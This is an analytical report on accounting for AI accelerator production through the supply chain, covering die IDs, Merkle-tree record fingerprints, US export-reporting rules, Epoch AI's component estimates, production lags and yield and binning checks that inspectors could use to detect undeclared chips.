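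The packager then has to record which dies went into which package. yieldWerx's *Semiconductor Traceability Using Lot Genealogy For Multi-Chip Modules* describes software that makes these links using either the ID in the die or a two-dimensional barcode on the package. Semiconductor Digest's *Die Traceability* explains an alternative in which each substrate has an ID and a map shows which die went where on it. Huntley's *Single Device Traceability in Assembly without ECID* also covers tracking individual devices through assembly when the dies have no electronic ID.

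For an accelerator, the packaging record would list two die IDs, eight HBM stack numbers and the new package's serial number. The server maker would add which board carries the package and which server holds the board. An inspector who finds an accelerator in a data centre could then trace its two dies to their positions on particular wafers. Data-centre companies have their own reasons to want such records. At a US government event on chip traceability, Google and Microsoft staff argued that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do it alone (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, *Chip Traceability Viewpoint*, 2026).

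These links allow checks that totals and package numbers don't. The same die can't be in two packages, so a repeated ID means an error or a forgery. A die that the test house recorded as scrap shouldn't be in any package, and finding one in a working accelerator would be strong evidence that someone had lied about yield. The coordinates also reveal some omissions. If every wafer has 62 dies and the record for one wafer lists 58, four dies are unrecorded. But inspectors can't detect the omission of a whole lot this way unless they also know how many lots the foundry started.

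### Publishing a fingerprint of TSMC's records

An ID ledger is useful only if nobody has altered it. Cankaya worries that an employee working for smugglers could delete the entries for the chips they took, and notes that Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025 for allegedly stealing TSMC's process secrets. Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its records now, before any dispute about them arises.

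The fingerprint relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of characters. Changing the data changes the string, and it is practically impossible to work backwards from the string or to find other data that produce the same one. TSMC would hash the record of each chip, join the results in pairs and hash each pair:

parent hash = H(left hash, right hash)

Repeating this leaves a single string, the root of a Merkle tree. The illustrative year's 2,015,000 good dies take 21 rounds. TSMC would publish only the root, and a new one whenever it added a batch of IDs. To prove later that a chip was in the record, TSMC would show an inspector that chip's entry and 21 other hashes, from which the inspector could recompute the root. If someone had deleted or changed an entry since publication, the full record would no longer produce the published root.

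Cankaya says that this would cost practically nothing and reveal nothing sensitive. The technique is well established. Since 2013, public logs have used it to record more than 2.5 billion of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

The proposal assumes that TSMC has the records. Cankaya infers this from industry practice and cites no TSMC document. The Texas Instruments and Microchip manuals show that the practice exists, but only for those companies' own products. For chips made by TSMC, the list that matches IDs to an accelerator's dies might belong to Nvidia or a test house. TSMC very probably keeps wafer and lot records, since it could hardly run its factories without them. Only TSMC and its customers can say whether it also holds a complete archive of the IDs of every AI chip.

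A fingerprint can't show whether the record was complete when TSMC made it. Suppose the foundry leaves out the 20,000 dies needed for 10,000 secret accelerators. At 65% yield, they come from about 500 wafers, or 1% of the year's production, and the root computed without them is still valid. Cankaya considers this threat "somewhat contrived", because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and then keep potential whistleblowers quiet. That is a good answer for chips made before any agreement existed, but a weak one for chips made afterwards, when a government that wanted secret accelerators would have a strong reason to keep them out of the record from the start.

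The fingerprint would still help in such a case, because an accelerator whose dies weren't in the published record would be evidence of undeclared production. But inspectors would have to find such an accelerator first. The fingerprint also doesn't show where a chip went. To track chips, Cankaya points to a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin, in which each firm along the chain adds its digital signature to a chip's ID when it hands the chip over.

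### Reporting duties that already exist

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule for foundries that is the nearest thing to a legal duty to report chip production. Unless they can show otherwise, foundries and packagers must presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one is a restricted AI chip, which needs an export licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that designers can misstate what a chip will do, and a foundry that doesn't control the packaging may not find out. A customer could order a die just small enough to avoid suspicion and have another company build it into a package powerful enough to need a licence. Separate accounts for dies and packages would help to expose this.

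Under the rule, BIS put 33 companies on a list of approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. Other designers can be "authorized" if they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries, have no parent company in an arms-embargoed country, and agree to supply information. Foundries must report quarterly on the restricted chips they sell to authorized designers, giving the designer, product name, model number if known, and quantity.

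They don't have to report sales to approved designers. This exemption makes sense for a rule meant to catch unfamiliar customers who lie about their chips, but it leaves most of the world's AI accelerators out of the count. If the designer in the illustrative year were Nvidia, none of the 50,000 wafers would appear in these reports.

Coverage may even shrink, because a designer drops out of the reports once it is approved. Under BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), authorized designers have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which they can keep their status for 180 days. BIS expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers. On these terms, from the middle of 2027 the reports would mainly cover companies waiting for a decision.

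BIS tightened the presumption on 19 November 2026, leaving designers in some countries fewer ways to overcome it. Three days later, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reported that TSMC had stopped some deliveries while customers proved that their chips complied. Governments can evidently get a foundry to demand information from its customers at short notice. But none of the four main changes listed in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) extends the quarterly reports to approved designers.

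Even the designers covered by the rule only have to report their sales. The quarterly report doesn't include figures that could be checked against those sales, such as wafers started, dies scrapped, stock on hand, HBM received or packages completed.

Other rules create records further down the chain. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies there if the exporter files reports. Malaysia has required 30 days' notice of AI chip exports since 14 July 2025, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*. A US rule of January 2026, published in the Federal Register, lets some accelerators go to China only if each product's shipments to China and Macau are at most half its shipments to American customers. To comply, sellers must keep totals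 by destination, which a government can check only against a count from another source.

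## Turning dies, memory stacks and packages into comparable counts

An inspector has to convert wafer and accelerator counts to a common unit before subtracting one from the other, and each conversion depends on numbers that a firm might get wrong or misstate.

### The conversion formulas

The simplest approach is to start with a number of finished accelerators, N, and work out what went into them:

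Logic wafers = N × d ÷ (w × y × p)

Packaging wafers = N ÷ (k × p)

HBM stacks = N × s ÷ p

Here each accelerator has d dies and s memory stacks. A logic wafer holds w dies, and y is the share of them that are usable. The packaging yield, p, is the share of packages that survive packaging and final test. A CoWoS line mounts dies and stacks on a packaging wafer, a disc of interposers that holds k packages.

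Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because the dies and memory in a failed package are normally scrapped with it. The formulas follow Epoch AI's, except that Epoch AI includes d in its figure for dies per wafer and measures HBM in dollars, using the gigabytes in each accelerator and the price per gigabyte.

A count of GPUs can differ by a factor of two depending on whether "GPU" means a die or a package. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Epoch AI points out that Huang was counting dies. Each Blackwell package has two, so the number of accelerators was 3 million.

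### The illustrative year, with 20,000 packages missing

The table works through the illustrative year in order. It uses the earlier assumptions and one new one, that 15 packages fit on a packaging wafer.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 50,000 wafers × 62 | 3,100,000 |
| Usable dies | 3,100,000 × 65% | 2,015,000 |
| Packages started (pairs of dies) | 2,015,000 ÷ 2 | 1,007,500 |
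| HBM stacks | 1,007,500 × 8 | 8,060,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 1,007,500 ÷ 15 | About 67,200 |
| Finished accelerators | 1,007,500 × 97% | 977,275 |
| Servers | 977,275 ÷ 8 | 122,159, with three accelerators left over |

The formulas give the same numbers in reverse. For example, 977,275 × 2 ÷ (62 × 0.65 × 0.97) comes to 50,000 wafers.

Suppose that someone removes 20,000 good packages. The effect on the accounts depends on where this happens. Each row of the next table shows the difference an inspector would find between the two sides of a balance. In this example, the packaging line's account includes final test and correctly records 30,225 failed packages, and no stage carries stock over between years.

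| Balance | Taken before the packager counts them out | Taken on the way to the server makers | Taken after the servers are delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies on wafers, less good and bad dies recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good dies received, less dies in shipped and failed packages | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| HBM stacks received, less stacks in shipped and failed packages | 160,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerators shipped, less accelerators received by server makers | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
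| Accelerators in servers shipped, less accelerators in data centres | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |

The theft changes only the balances that span the point where it happens. If the packages disappear inside the packaging plant, the server makers build 2,500 fewer servers, but their own accounts still balance because they received everything the packager says it sent. The wafer balance doesn't change in any of the three cases, because the foundry made all the dies.

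A direct comparison of wafers with installed accelerators would cover all three thefts, but the uncertain yield could hide any of them. A chain with no theft would produce the same 957,275 accelerators if 63.7% of its dies were usable instead of 65%. The balances between neighbouring stages also show whether to search first in the packaging plant, on the road or in the data centre.

### Epoch AI's component model

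The best public example of these conversions applied to real firms is the model behind Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, published in May 2026. It covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

The model starts with the number of accelerators. To estimate this for Nvidia, Epoch AI splits the company's AI hardware revenue among chip models, based on Nvidia's remarks to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price for that model. It adds chips that Nvidia had made but not sold, and assigns their parts to the quarters in which factories probably used them. Formulas like those above then convert the accelerator counts into quantities of logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM. The yields are also estimates, typically 50–85% for large dies and 95–99% for the more mature forms of CoWoS.

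The last step compares this demand with an estimate of world supply, which Epoch AI makes separately for each part:

- **Logic wafers:** TSMC publishes its revenue from each manufacturing process. Its three-nanometre wafers brought in $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and at about $20,000 each that is 400,000 wafers. Assuming that TSMC has 90% of the market, the world total was about 445,000.
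- **CoWoS wafers:** Industry reports put monthly capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. The model assumes steady growth in between.
- **HBM:** The model divides a memory maker's HBM revenue by its estimated share of the market.

Because so many inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from a range for each. These are its central results for 2025:

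| Part | Share used by the four designers | Share used by Nvidia | Four designers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | About 10% | 7.4% | $7.0 billion |
| CoWoS wafers | About 87% | 58.5% | $8.3 billion |
| HBM | About 90% | 69.3% | $31.5 billion |

Phones and other products use most advanced logic wafers, so a foundry's total wafer count is of limited use for detecting extra AI chips. Making 20,000 extra accelerators in the illustrative chain takes about 1,020 wafers, while Epoch AI's figures imply a world supply of 3.8 million advanced logic wafers in 2025. The extra wafers would go unnoticed in that total, so the foundry has to report wafers by chip design. HBM and CoWoS go mostly to AI accelerators, so there are fewer other products to separate out.

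The supply left over goes into a row called "Other". It looks like an unaccounted-for quantity, and in one case, the last quarter of 2024, it coincided with reported stockpiling of memory by Chinese companies before US export controls took effect at the end of December. The four designers' purchases did not account for about $2.65 billion of HBM that quarter, or 36% of supply. The unexplained share fell to 15% in the following quarter.

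But "Other" also contains purchases by designers the model doesn't cover, unused capacity, stock held by suppliers, and error. All three demand figures also come from the same estimate of accelerators sold, so they will always be consistent with each other. If a packager secretly made 20,000 accelerators, the model would understate the use of all three parts and count the difference as "Other".

### Parts arrive before accelerators leave

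Factories use an accelerator's parts weeks before the accelerator is sold. Epoch AI assumes that the foundry finishes the logic wafer ten weeks before the sale, and that the dies and HBM enter packaging eight weeks before it. A quarter has 13 weeks, so about 77% of the logic for one quarter's sales falls in the previous quarter. For packaging and HBM, Epoch AI uses a simple split of two-thirds in the previous quarter and one-third in the quarter of the sale.

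These lags are rough. Epoch AI gives 8–14 weeks for logic, 6–10 for packaging and 8–16 for HBM. Its page of answers about the same model gives 12 weeks for logic, and its *AI chip supply chain constraints* uses 16. Small shifts in the lag have large effects in a growing market. In that analysis, moving the year's window back by eight weeks reduced the HBM supply available for 2025's chips from $35 billion to $31.6 billion, although HBM production was unchanged.

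Growth creates the false gap. The next table applies the two-thirds split to Epoch AI's central estimates of H100 sales in 2023, when Nvidia was rapidly increasing production. It ignores packaging losses.

| Quarter of 2023 | H100s sold | H100s' worth of HBM used | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56,536 | 119,424 | 62,888 |
| Second | 150,868 | 223,377 | 72,509 |
| Third | 259,631 | 367,992 | 108,361 |
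| Fourth | 422,172 | 507,726 | 85,554 |
| Whole year | 889,207 | 1,218,519 | 329,312 |

An inspector who compared memory used with accelerators sold in the same quarter would conclude that a third of a million H100s had vanished. All of them were simply still in production. The size of the false gap is

False gap = ⅔ × (next quarter's sales − this quarter's sales)

Annual totals still contain this error, which is the difference between production in the first quarters of two successive years. When production falls, the error changes sign, so an unaligned account could show no gap even after a theft.

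Growth is still fast enough for the false gap to matter. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its revenue rose by 20% in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the illustrative chain's output grew that fast, the false gap would be about 13% of a quarter's sales, or 33,000 accelerators, which is more than the 20,000 packages stolen in the earlier example.

Epoch AI has to estimate lags because it works from outside the factories. An inspector with access to them can avoid estimating lags by using the nuclear formula, which subtracts closing stock. If that stock includes work in process, parts that have arrived but not yet left are counted, and the false gap disappears.

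Inspectors then need to check the amount of work in process. If the packaging line starts 1,007,500 packages evenly over a year and each takes eight weeks to leave, about 155,000 are in process at any time, containing 1.24 million HBM stacks. A packager that overstated the number of packages in process by 13% could hide 20,000 accelerators. Inspectors also need to know how far each lot has progressed, because a finished wafer awaiting test has used logic capacity but no HBM. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Nvidia's unfinished chips had reached packaging by January 2026, with a range of 55–82%. In its analysis with the 16-week lag, it assumed that half had.

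Parts can also wait before they enter the packaging line. A die bank is a store of finished dies that a designer keeps until it decides how many to package. While the bank grows, the foundry's count exceeds the packager's. When the designer draws it down, the packager can ship more accelerators than could be made from recent wafers. Designers also buy memory ahead of need, especially when it is scarce. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of the company's inventory to data-centre GPUs and assumes that about half of the raw materials in that share was HBM, which implies roughly $1.4 billion of memory not yet in any accelerator.

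An inspector shouldn't add orders for future parts to the stock until the goods arrive. Nvidia's supply commitments, which are promises to buy, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing.

### Chips that Nvidia made but did not sell

Finished accelerators can sit in a warehouse for much longer than any production lag. Export rules have produced two large examples.

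The H20 was a weakened GPU that Nvidia designed for China. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the chip there, and Nvidia said in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the H20 had no other market. Epoch AI divides a $1.9 billion write-down of Nvidia's H20 inventory by the cost of making each chip and gets 600,000–700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports. It estimates that Nvidia completed 9% of them in December 2024, 69% in the first three months of 2025 and 22% in April. Their wafers and memory would therefore appear in suppliers' figures for late 2024 and early 2025, with no matching chip sales.

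NVIDIA (2025) reported a total H20 charge of $4.5 billion, which included commitments to buy parts as well as existing stock. Dividing the full charge by the same cost per chip would give about 1.5 million H20s, most of which never existed. A write-down changes only a chip's value in the company's books. The chip is still in the warehouse and has to stay in a count meant to detect diversion.

Some written-down chips are later sold and appear in the sales figures. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X accelerators in 2025, then reversed $360 million of the write-down when it received export licences and sold some of the chips. Epoch AI leaves those later sales out of its ordinary count so that it doesn't include the same chips twice.

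Nvidia's H200s are the larger example. *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, put the company's stock at 700,000 at the end of 2025. About 100,000 of these were GH200s, which combine the GPU with a central processor. Epoch AI guesses that Nvidia completed 45% of the stock in the third quarter and the rest over the other three quarters. An H200 uses six HBM stacks, so an inspector who compared memory deliveries with sales would have found about 4.2 million stacks missing from the sales figures, more than half of the illustrative year's supply.

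Nvidia then made about 250,000 more in early 2026, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The first H200s reached China only in August 2026 (Stan (2026), *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping to China, after $2.4 billion of sales in the latest quarter (Betz (2026), *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At the $27,000 per chip that Reuters reported, those sales amount to only about 89,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold others elsewhere, so the public can't tell how many are left. An H200 finished in March 2025 could easily have waited 17 months for a buyer, and no fixed lag between production and sale would have put it in the right quarter.

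An inspector with access can check a warehouse of finished chips with little effort by sampling serial numbers. Finding out who holds the stock may be harder. Google and Amazon have outside partners manage their chip production, so unsold chips don't appear on either company's balance sheet, and Epoch AI has to extrapolate from production trends instead.

### Different models and different memory

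So far every accelerator in the illustrative chain has had two dies and eight stacks, but a real packaging line handles several models at once. IFP lists six stacks for an H200 and eight for a B200, so the memory for 100,000 H200s is enough for only 75,000 B200s. If an inspector knew that the packaging line had received 8,060,000 stacks, but not which models they were for, the line could have started anywhere from 1,007,500 to 1,343,333 packages.

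A dishonest packager could exploit this by, for example, declaring 100,000 eight-stack packages but building six-stack ones. That would leave 200,000 stacks, enough for 25,000 secret eight-stack accelerators, and the memory total would still balance. The deception is harder if the foundry reports dies by design, because an H200 has one large die and a B200 has two of a different design.

Customers book capacity at TSMC years ahead, but IFP explains that they often choose the product much later, so contracts don't settle the mix of chips in advance. In March 2026 Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from H200s to its newer Vera Rubin chips while it waited for China to approve imports. An inspector therefore needs the model recorded when the foundry starts each wafer and again when the packager starts each package.

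Stacks also differ in height. An "8-high" stack contains eight memory dies and a "12-high" stack twelve, and an accelerator designed for one can't take the other. Converting between gigabytes and accelerators requires knowing the type of accelerator, because the results vary widely. The illustrative 8,060,000 stacks hold about 193 million gigabytes if each has 24. That would be enough for 1,007,500 B200 packages at 192 gigabytes each, but only 671,667 B300 packages at 288.

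The Chinese stockpile of late 2024 shows how much can depend on the assumed capacity of a memory stack. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December alone. Epoch AI assumes 16 gigabytes a stack, because that is what Huawei's Ascend 910B uses, and values the shipment at $1.3–1.7 billion. With 24 gigabytes a stack and the same price per gigabyte, it would be worth $2.0–2.5 billion. The lower valuation would account for between half and two-thirds of that quarter's "Other", and the higher one for at least three-quarters.

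Memory also comes in generations, such as HBM3e and the newer HBM4, which have different prices, so a count in dollars can rise while the number of stacks stays the same. Counting memory wafers wouldn't show how many stacks belong to each generation, because SK hynix and Micron make the dies for both on the same production process and can shift output between them. The most useful record is the number of finished stacks of each height, capacity and generation.

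Some accelerators use neither HBM nor CoWoS. Groq, which Epoch AI doesn't track, built its first chips with the memory on the processor die, and Nvidia's L40 uses ordinary graphics memory. A firm could make such chips in secret without leaving a gap in the HBM or CoWoS figures, so inspectors would have to rely on the foundry's count of wafers for each chip design, test records and the ordinary packaging plants where the dies go next.

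## Allowing for yield, binning and partly disabled dies

An inspector who knows exactly how many wafers a foundry processed may still be uncertain by hundreds of thousands about how many chips it made. The dimensions of the wafer and die determine how many dies fit, but the number that work depends on where defects fall, and the number the designer can sell depends on how much damage its products tolerate.

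### From a wafer to its perfect dies

A standard wafer is 300 mm across. Epoch AI assumes that the outermost 3 mm produces nothing, which leaves a disc 294 mm wide with an area of about 67,900 mm². Each of the two dies in Nvidia's B200 covers about 800 mm², according to Epoch AI's *B200 cost breakdown*, and dividing one area by the other gives 85 dies. But rectangles don't fill a circle, so the usual formulas subtract the dies that would hang over the edge. *SIAM* (2021), a paper on chips built from several dies, uses this version, where D is the diameter and A the area of a die:

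Dies per wafer = πD² ÷ (4A) − πD ÷ √(2A)

For the 800 mm² die this is 84.9 − 23.1, or about 62, the figure in the illustrative chain.

Formulas like this are approximations. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compared several with exact counts for dies of different areas and proportions, and supplied coefficients that make them accurate enough. An inspector with access to the factory can count the dies on a wafer directly. That's worth doing because foundries sometimes have to use die positions for test structures (Semiconductor Digest). A foundry that falsely claimed one such position per wafer would gain 50,000 undeclared dies in the illustrative year.

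Some of the 62 dies will have defects, such as a stray particle or a broken wire. The simplest yield model, the Poisson model, assumes that defects land independently and at random. If D₀ is the average number of defects per square centimetre, the share of dies with none is

Y = e^(−D₀A)

An 800 mm² die is 8 cm², so at 0.1 defects per cm² the yield Y is e^(−0.8), or 45%. About 28 dies on each wafer have no defects.

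Real defects tend to cluster. Several defects on one die ruin only that die and spare its neighbours, which is why *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls the Poisson model badly pessimistic for large chips. The negative binomial model adds a clustering parameter, α, which is smaller when defects cluster more:

Y = (1 + D₀A ÷ α)^(−α)

*Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips made of several dies, describes this as one of the two most widely used yield models. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) still uses it, with a range of values for both D₀ and α in each manufacturing process. The choice of α matters a good deal for large dies. At the same 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 49% of the dies are perfect if α is 3 and 56% if α is 1. The difference between 45% and 56% is about 330,000 dies in the illustrative year.

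### Selling dies with defects

The illustrative chain uses 65% of its dies, more than the 45% that are perfect under the Poisson model. The difference comes from harvesting, which means selling imperfect dies with their faulty parts switched off. The same model gives the number of defects on each die.

| Defects on the die | Share of dies | Dies in the illustrative year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 1,393,000 |
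| One | 35.9% | 1,114,000 |
| Two | 14.4% | 446,000 |
| Three or more | 4.7% | 147,000 |

An AI processor consists largely of copies of the same block, and a designer can include more copies than the product needs. Suppose these blocks cover 56% of the die and the product can spare one of them. A die with a single defect then has a 56% chance of still being usable, which saves about 20% of all dies and brings the usable share to 65%.

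If the product can spare two blocks, the usable share rises to nearly 70%, which adds 140,000 dies with no change in the factory. A declared yield is therefore of little use to an inspector who doesn't know what the designer counts as usable. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) models this in more detail, simulating faults across a die with spare parts to see whether the remaining parts can still communicate. This requires a detailed plan of the chip, which a designer may not want to share.

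### One die design, several products

At wafer test, test equipment checks a die's blocks separately and measures its speed and power use. Software then assigns the die to a category, or bin, which determines the products it can go into. For example, Nvidia's H100 uses the GH100 die, which measures 814 mm² and has 144 processor blocks, which NVIDIA (2022) calls streaming multiprocessors. None of the products below uses all 144 blocks.

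| Product | Working blocks | Blocks switched off | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM5 | 132 | 12 | 80 GB |
| H100 PCIe | 114 | 30 | 80 GB |
| H20 | 78 | 66 | 96 GB |

Both H100 versions also use only 50 of the die's 60 megabytes of cache and have five HBM stacks, although the design has room for six. According to *NVIDIA H100 specs*, a post by the GPU rental company Spheron, a die that can't run 132 blocks reliably can still become an H100 PCIe.

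The H20 figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024, compared with 2.67 million H100s and H200s. It is hard to believe that nearly a million dies each had more than 60 faulty blocks, so Nvidia almost certainly disabled many working ones. An inspector therefore can't infer a factory's defect count from the number of disabled blocks in its chips.

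Binning also lets a company understate its computing power in a way that a die count would miss. Epoch AI rates an H20 at about 0.15 H100-equivalents. If a company declared 100,000 H20s but left enough blocks on to make them H100s, the die count would still match, but the declaration would understate the computing power by about 85,000 H100-equivalents. To catch this, inspectors would have to switch on a sample of the finished accelerators and count the working blocks.

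A die's category can also change after the test. A die with 120 working blocks is a reject if the only product needs 132, but it becomes usable when the designer launches a version that needs only 114. Engineers may also relax a test limit that proved too strict, or find that a dirty probe caused the failure. If 5% of the illustrative year's 1,085,000 rejects became usable later, the packaging line would receive 54,250 more good dies than the original test results showed, enough for about 27,000 packages.

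Reclassifying rejected dies is legitimate, but a firm could also package undeclared dies and wait until somebody noticed before claiming they were reclassified rejects. Firms should therefore have to make a dated entry in the accounts, listing the die IDs, before any die leaves the reject store.

### What a false yield can hide

In the illustrative year, the firm could hide 31,000 dies by understating yield by one percentage point, enough for about 15,000 finished accelerators after packaging losses. It would also need 124,000 undeclared HBM stacks, unless the accelerator used no HBM.

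Chance can't explain a one-point gap in yield over a full year. If dies failed independently, chance would typically move the annual yield by only 0.03 points. Even if all the dies on a wafer always passed or failed together, the typical movement would be about 0.2 points. But an outsider doesn't know what the yield should have been. In the illustrative chain, the two ends of Epoch AI's 50–85% range differ by more than a million dies.

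A firm can understate its yield by editing the test results, setting the test limits so strictly that good dies fail, or not reporting an improvement. If the true yield rose from 65% to 67% and the declared yield stayed at 65%, the firm would gain 62,000 undeclared dies without reporting a suspicious drop in yield.

### Checking the declared yield

Checks should start with the test machine's own records. A wafer map shows the result for every die by position, so each of the 50,000 maps should have 62 entries. The failures should also cluster, as real defects do, which makes the number of good dies vary more from wafer to wafer than it would if dies failed independently. If a forger scattered false failures evenly, the maps would be too regular.

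But the forger doesn't have to change much. Hiding one percentage point of yield takes about two false failures for every three wafers, while the number of good dies on an honest wafer typically varies by four or more. A forger who placed the false failures beside real ones could probably escape notice. Raw measurements are harder to fake than a list of passes and failures, but a firm that tightened its test limits could fail good dies without faking any measurements, so inspectors would also need the history of the test program.

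Comparing lots, factories and products makes it harder to lie about only some of the output. If one lot of a design yields 65% and the next yields 58% on the same machines, the foundry should be able to show what went wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* explains that all of TSMC's largest sites use one central control system, with the same recipes and approach to managing yield, while each phase of a factory produces its own defect data. Results from different TSMC factories should therefore be fairly comparable. These comparisons would miss a company-wide lie that lowered every lot's reported yield by the same amount, and a central system might make such a lie easier to arrange.

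Comparisons between products are less reliable. In a report on Huawei, Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone processor and calculates that an 800 mm² die with the same defect density would have a yield of only 12%. The Poisson model gives that figure, but the negative binomial model with an α of 3 gives 19% from the same starting point. In the illustrative chain, a difference of seven percentage points is more than 200,000 dies. Differences in layout add to the error. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, calculates yield layer by layer and counts only the "critical area", where a defect would do harm. Two dies of equal size can therefore have different yields on the same process.

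Foundries also improve their yields with practice. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* reported that TSMC had reached 0.09 defects per square centimetre on its seven-nanometre process three quarters after high-volume production began, and that its five-nanometre process had fewer defects at the same stage. In 2025 TSMC showed similar curves for its newer processes and, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, said that defects fall faster when it makes more wafers and a wider variety of products. An inspector could use such curves to question a declared yield that had stopped improving.

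They are too coarse to settle the matter, though. If the illustrative chain had 0.09 defects per square centimetre instead of 0.1, its usable share would be about 68% instead of 65%, which amounts to 100,000 more dies. An inspector who read the density off a chart could easily be off by 0.01. Genuine production problems, such as a contaminated machine, also interrupt the curve.

Retesting a sample of the rejects would give more direct evidence. If the foundry declares a yield of 64% when the true yield is 65%, its 1,116,000 declared rejects include 31,000 good dies. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, retesting about 83 rejects would give a 90% chance of finding at least one good die.

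In practice the sample would have to be larger, because a few borderline dies will pass a second test even at an honest foundry. If 1% of genuine rejects passed, inspectors would need to test a few hundred dies to distinguish this from cheating, and they would need some independent way to estimate the 1%. They would also need the designer's test program, which is a closely held secret, and a test machine that the foundry doesn't control. A die should count as good if it could work in any product, since otherwise a firm could avoid detection by declaring only its most demanding product. Retesting finds good dies only if they are still in the reject bin. A firm that had already removed them would leave the bin short or fill it with other scrap.

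For this reason inspectors should count every die as well. The balance at wafer test then becomes

Wafers × 62 = good dies + rejected dies + positions used for test structures

The equation no longer includes yield, because every die has to be somewhere, whether the foundry calls it good or bad. Machines usually pick the good dies off a sawn wafer and leave the bad ones stuck to its backing film, so inspectors could compare the empty positions on a sample of films with the wafer maps.

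The drawback is that somebody has to account for more than a million pieces of scrap and keep them secure until inspectors have seen them destroyed. Broken dies are hard to count, and a firm might substitute worthless dies for good ones. Reading the electronic IDs would expose some substitutions, but a die with serious faults may not respond. Even so, counting every die and retesting a random sample of the rejects is probably the best combination, because neither check requires the inspector to guess the right yield. Maps, comparisons and learning curves are more useful for deciding which lots to sample.

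### Published yields at TSMC and SMIC

Outsiders can only estimate yields, and they have little data on TSMC's. Nvidia and TSMC don't publish the yield of Blackwell dies, so Epoch AI uses a range in its B200 estimate. Published defect densities allow a rough calculation. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) uses a density of 0.09 defects per cm² for TSMC's seven-nanometre process and estimates that about 60% of 510 mm² dies would be free of defects. Dies of this size make up a wafer-sized processor from Cerebras, which doesn't throw away the other 40% because it designs the processor to work around faults.

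Higher reported yields may not apply to large dies. Zafar's *TSMC crosses 90% 2nm yields* relays reports of a yield above 90% on TSMC's two-nanometre process, but these were for memory products. For 90% of 800 mm² dies to be free of defects, the Poisson model requires about 0.013 defects per square centimetre, a seventh of the density that TSMC announced for its seven-nanometre process in 2019.

There are more estimates for SMIC, China's leading foundry, mostly for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, and they disagree. Mizuho, a bank, estimated a yield of about 30% for 2025 (Wccftech's *Mizuho Huawei will likely sell over 700000 units of its Ascend 910*). Morgan Stanley gave the same figure for the Ascend 910B and expected 70% by 2027 (Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*). Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*,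 cite a Financial Times report of nearly 40% for the 910C, with a target of 60%.

The lowest Ascend yield figure may be a misunderstanding. A Korean report said that four out of five 910Bs were defective, but translations differed on whether those chips were useless or could be sold with some cores disabled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*. Tom's Hardware doubted that total yield was as low as 20%, because production would then make no financial sense. That is reasonable for an ordinary company, but a government that badly wants chips may pay for them anyway.

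It is also often unclear which yield a figure describes. *Chiplet Actuary* multiplies the yields for wafers, dies, packaging and final test to get a conventional chip's overall yield. The 910C has two dies in one package, and according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, industry sources told the think tank CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. If the Financial Times figure of 40% already includes that loss, about 53% of the dies are usable, compared with 40% if it doesn't.

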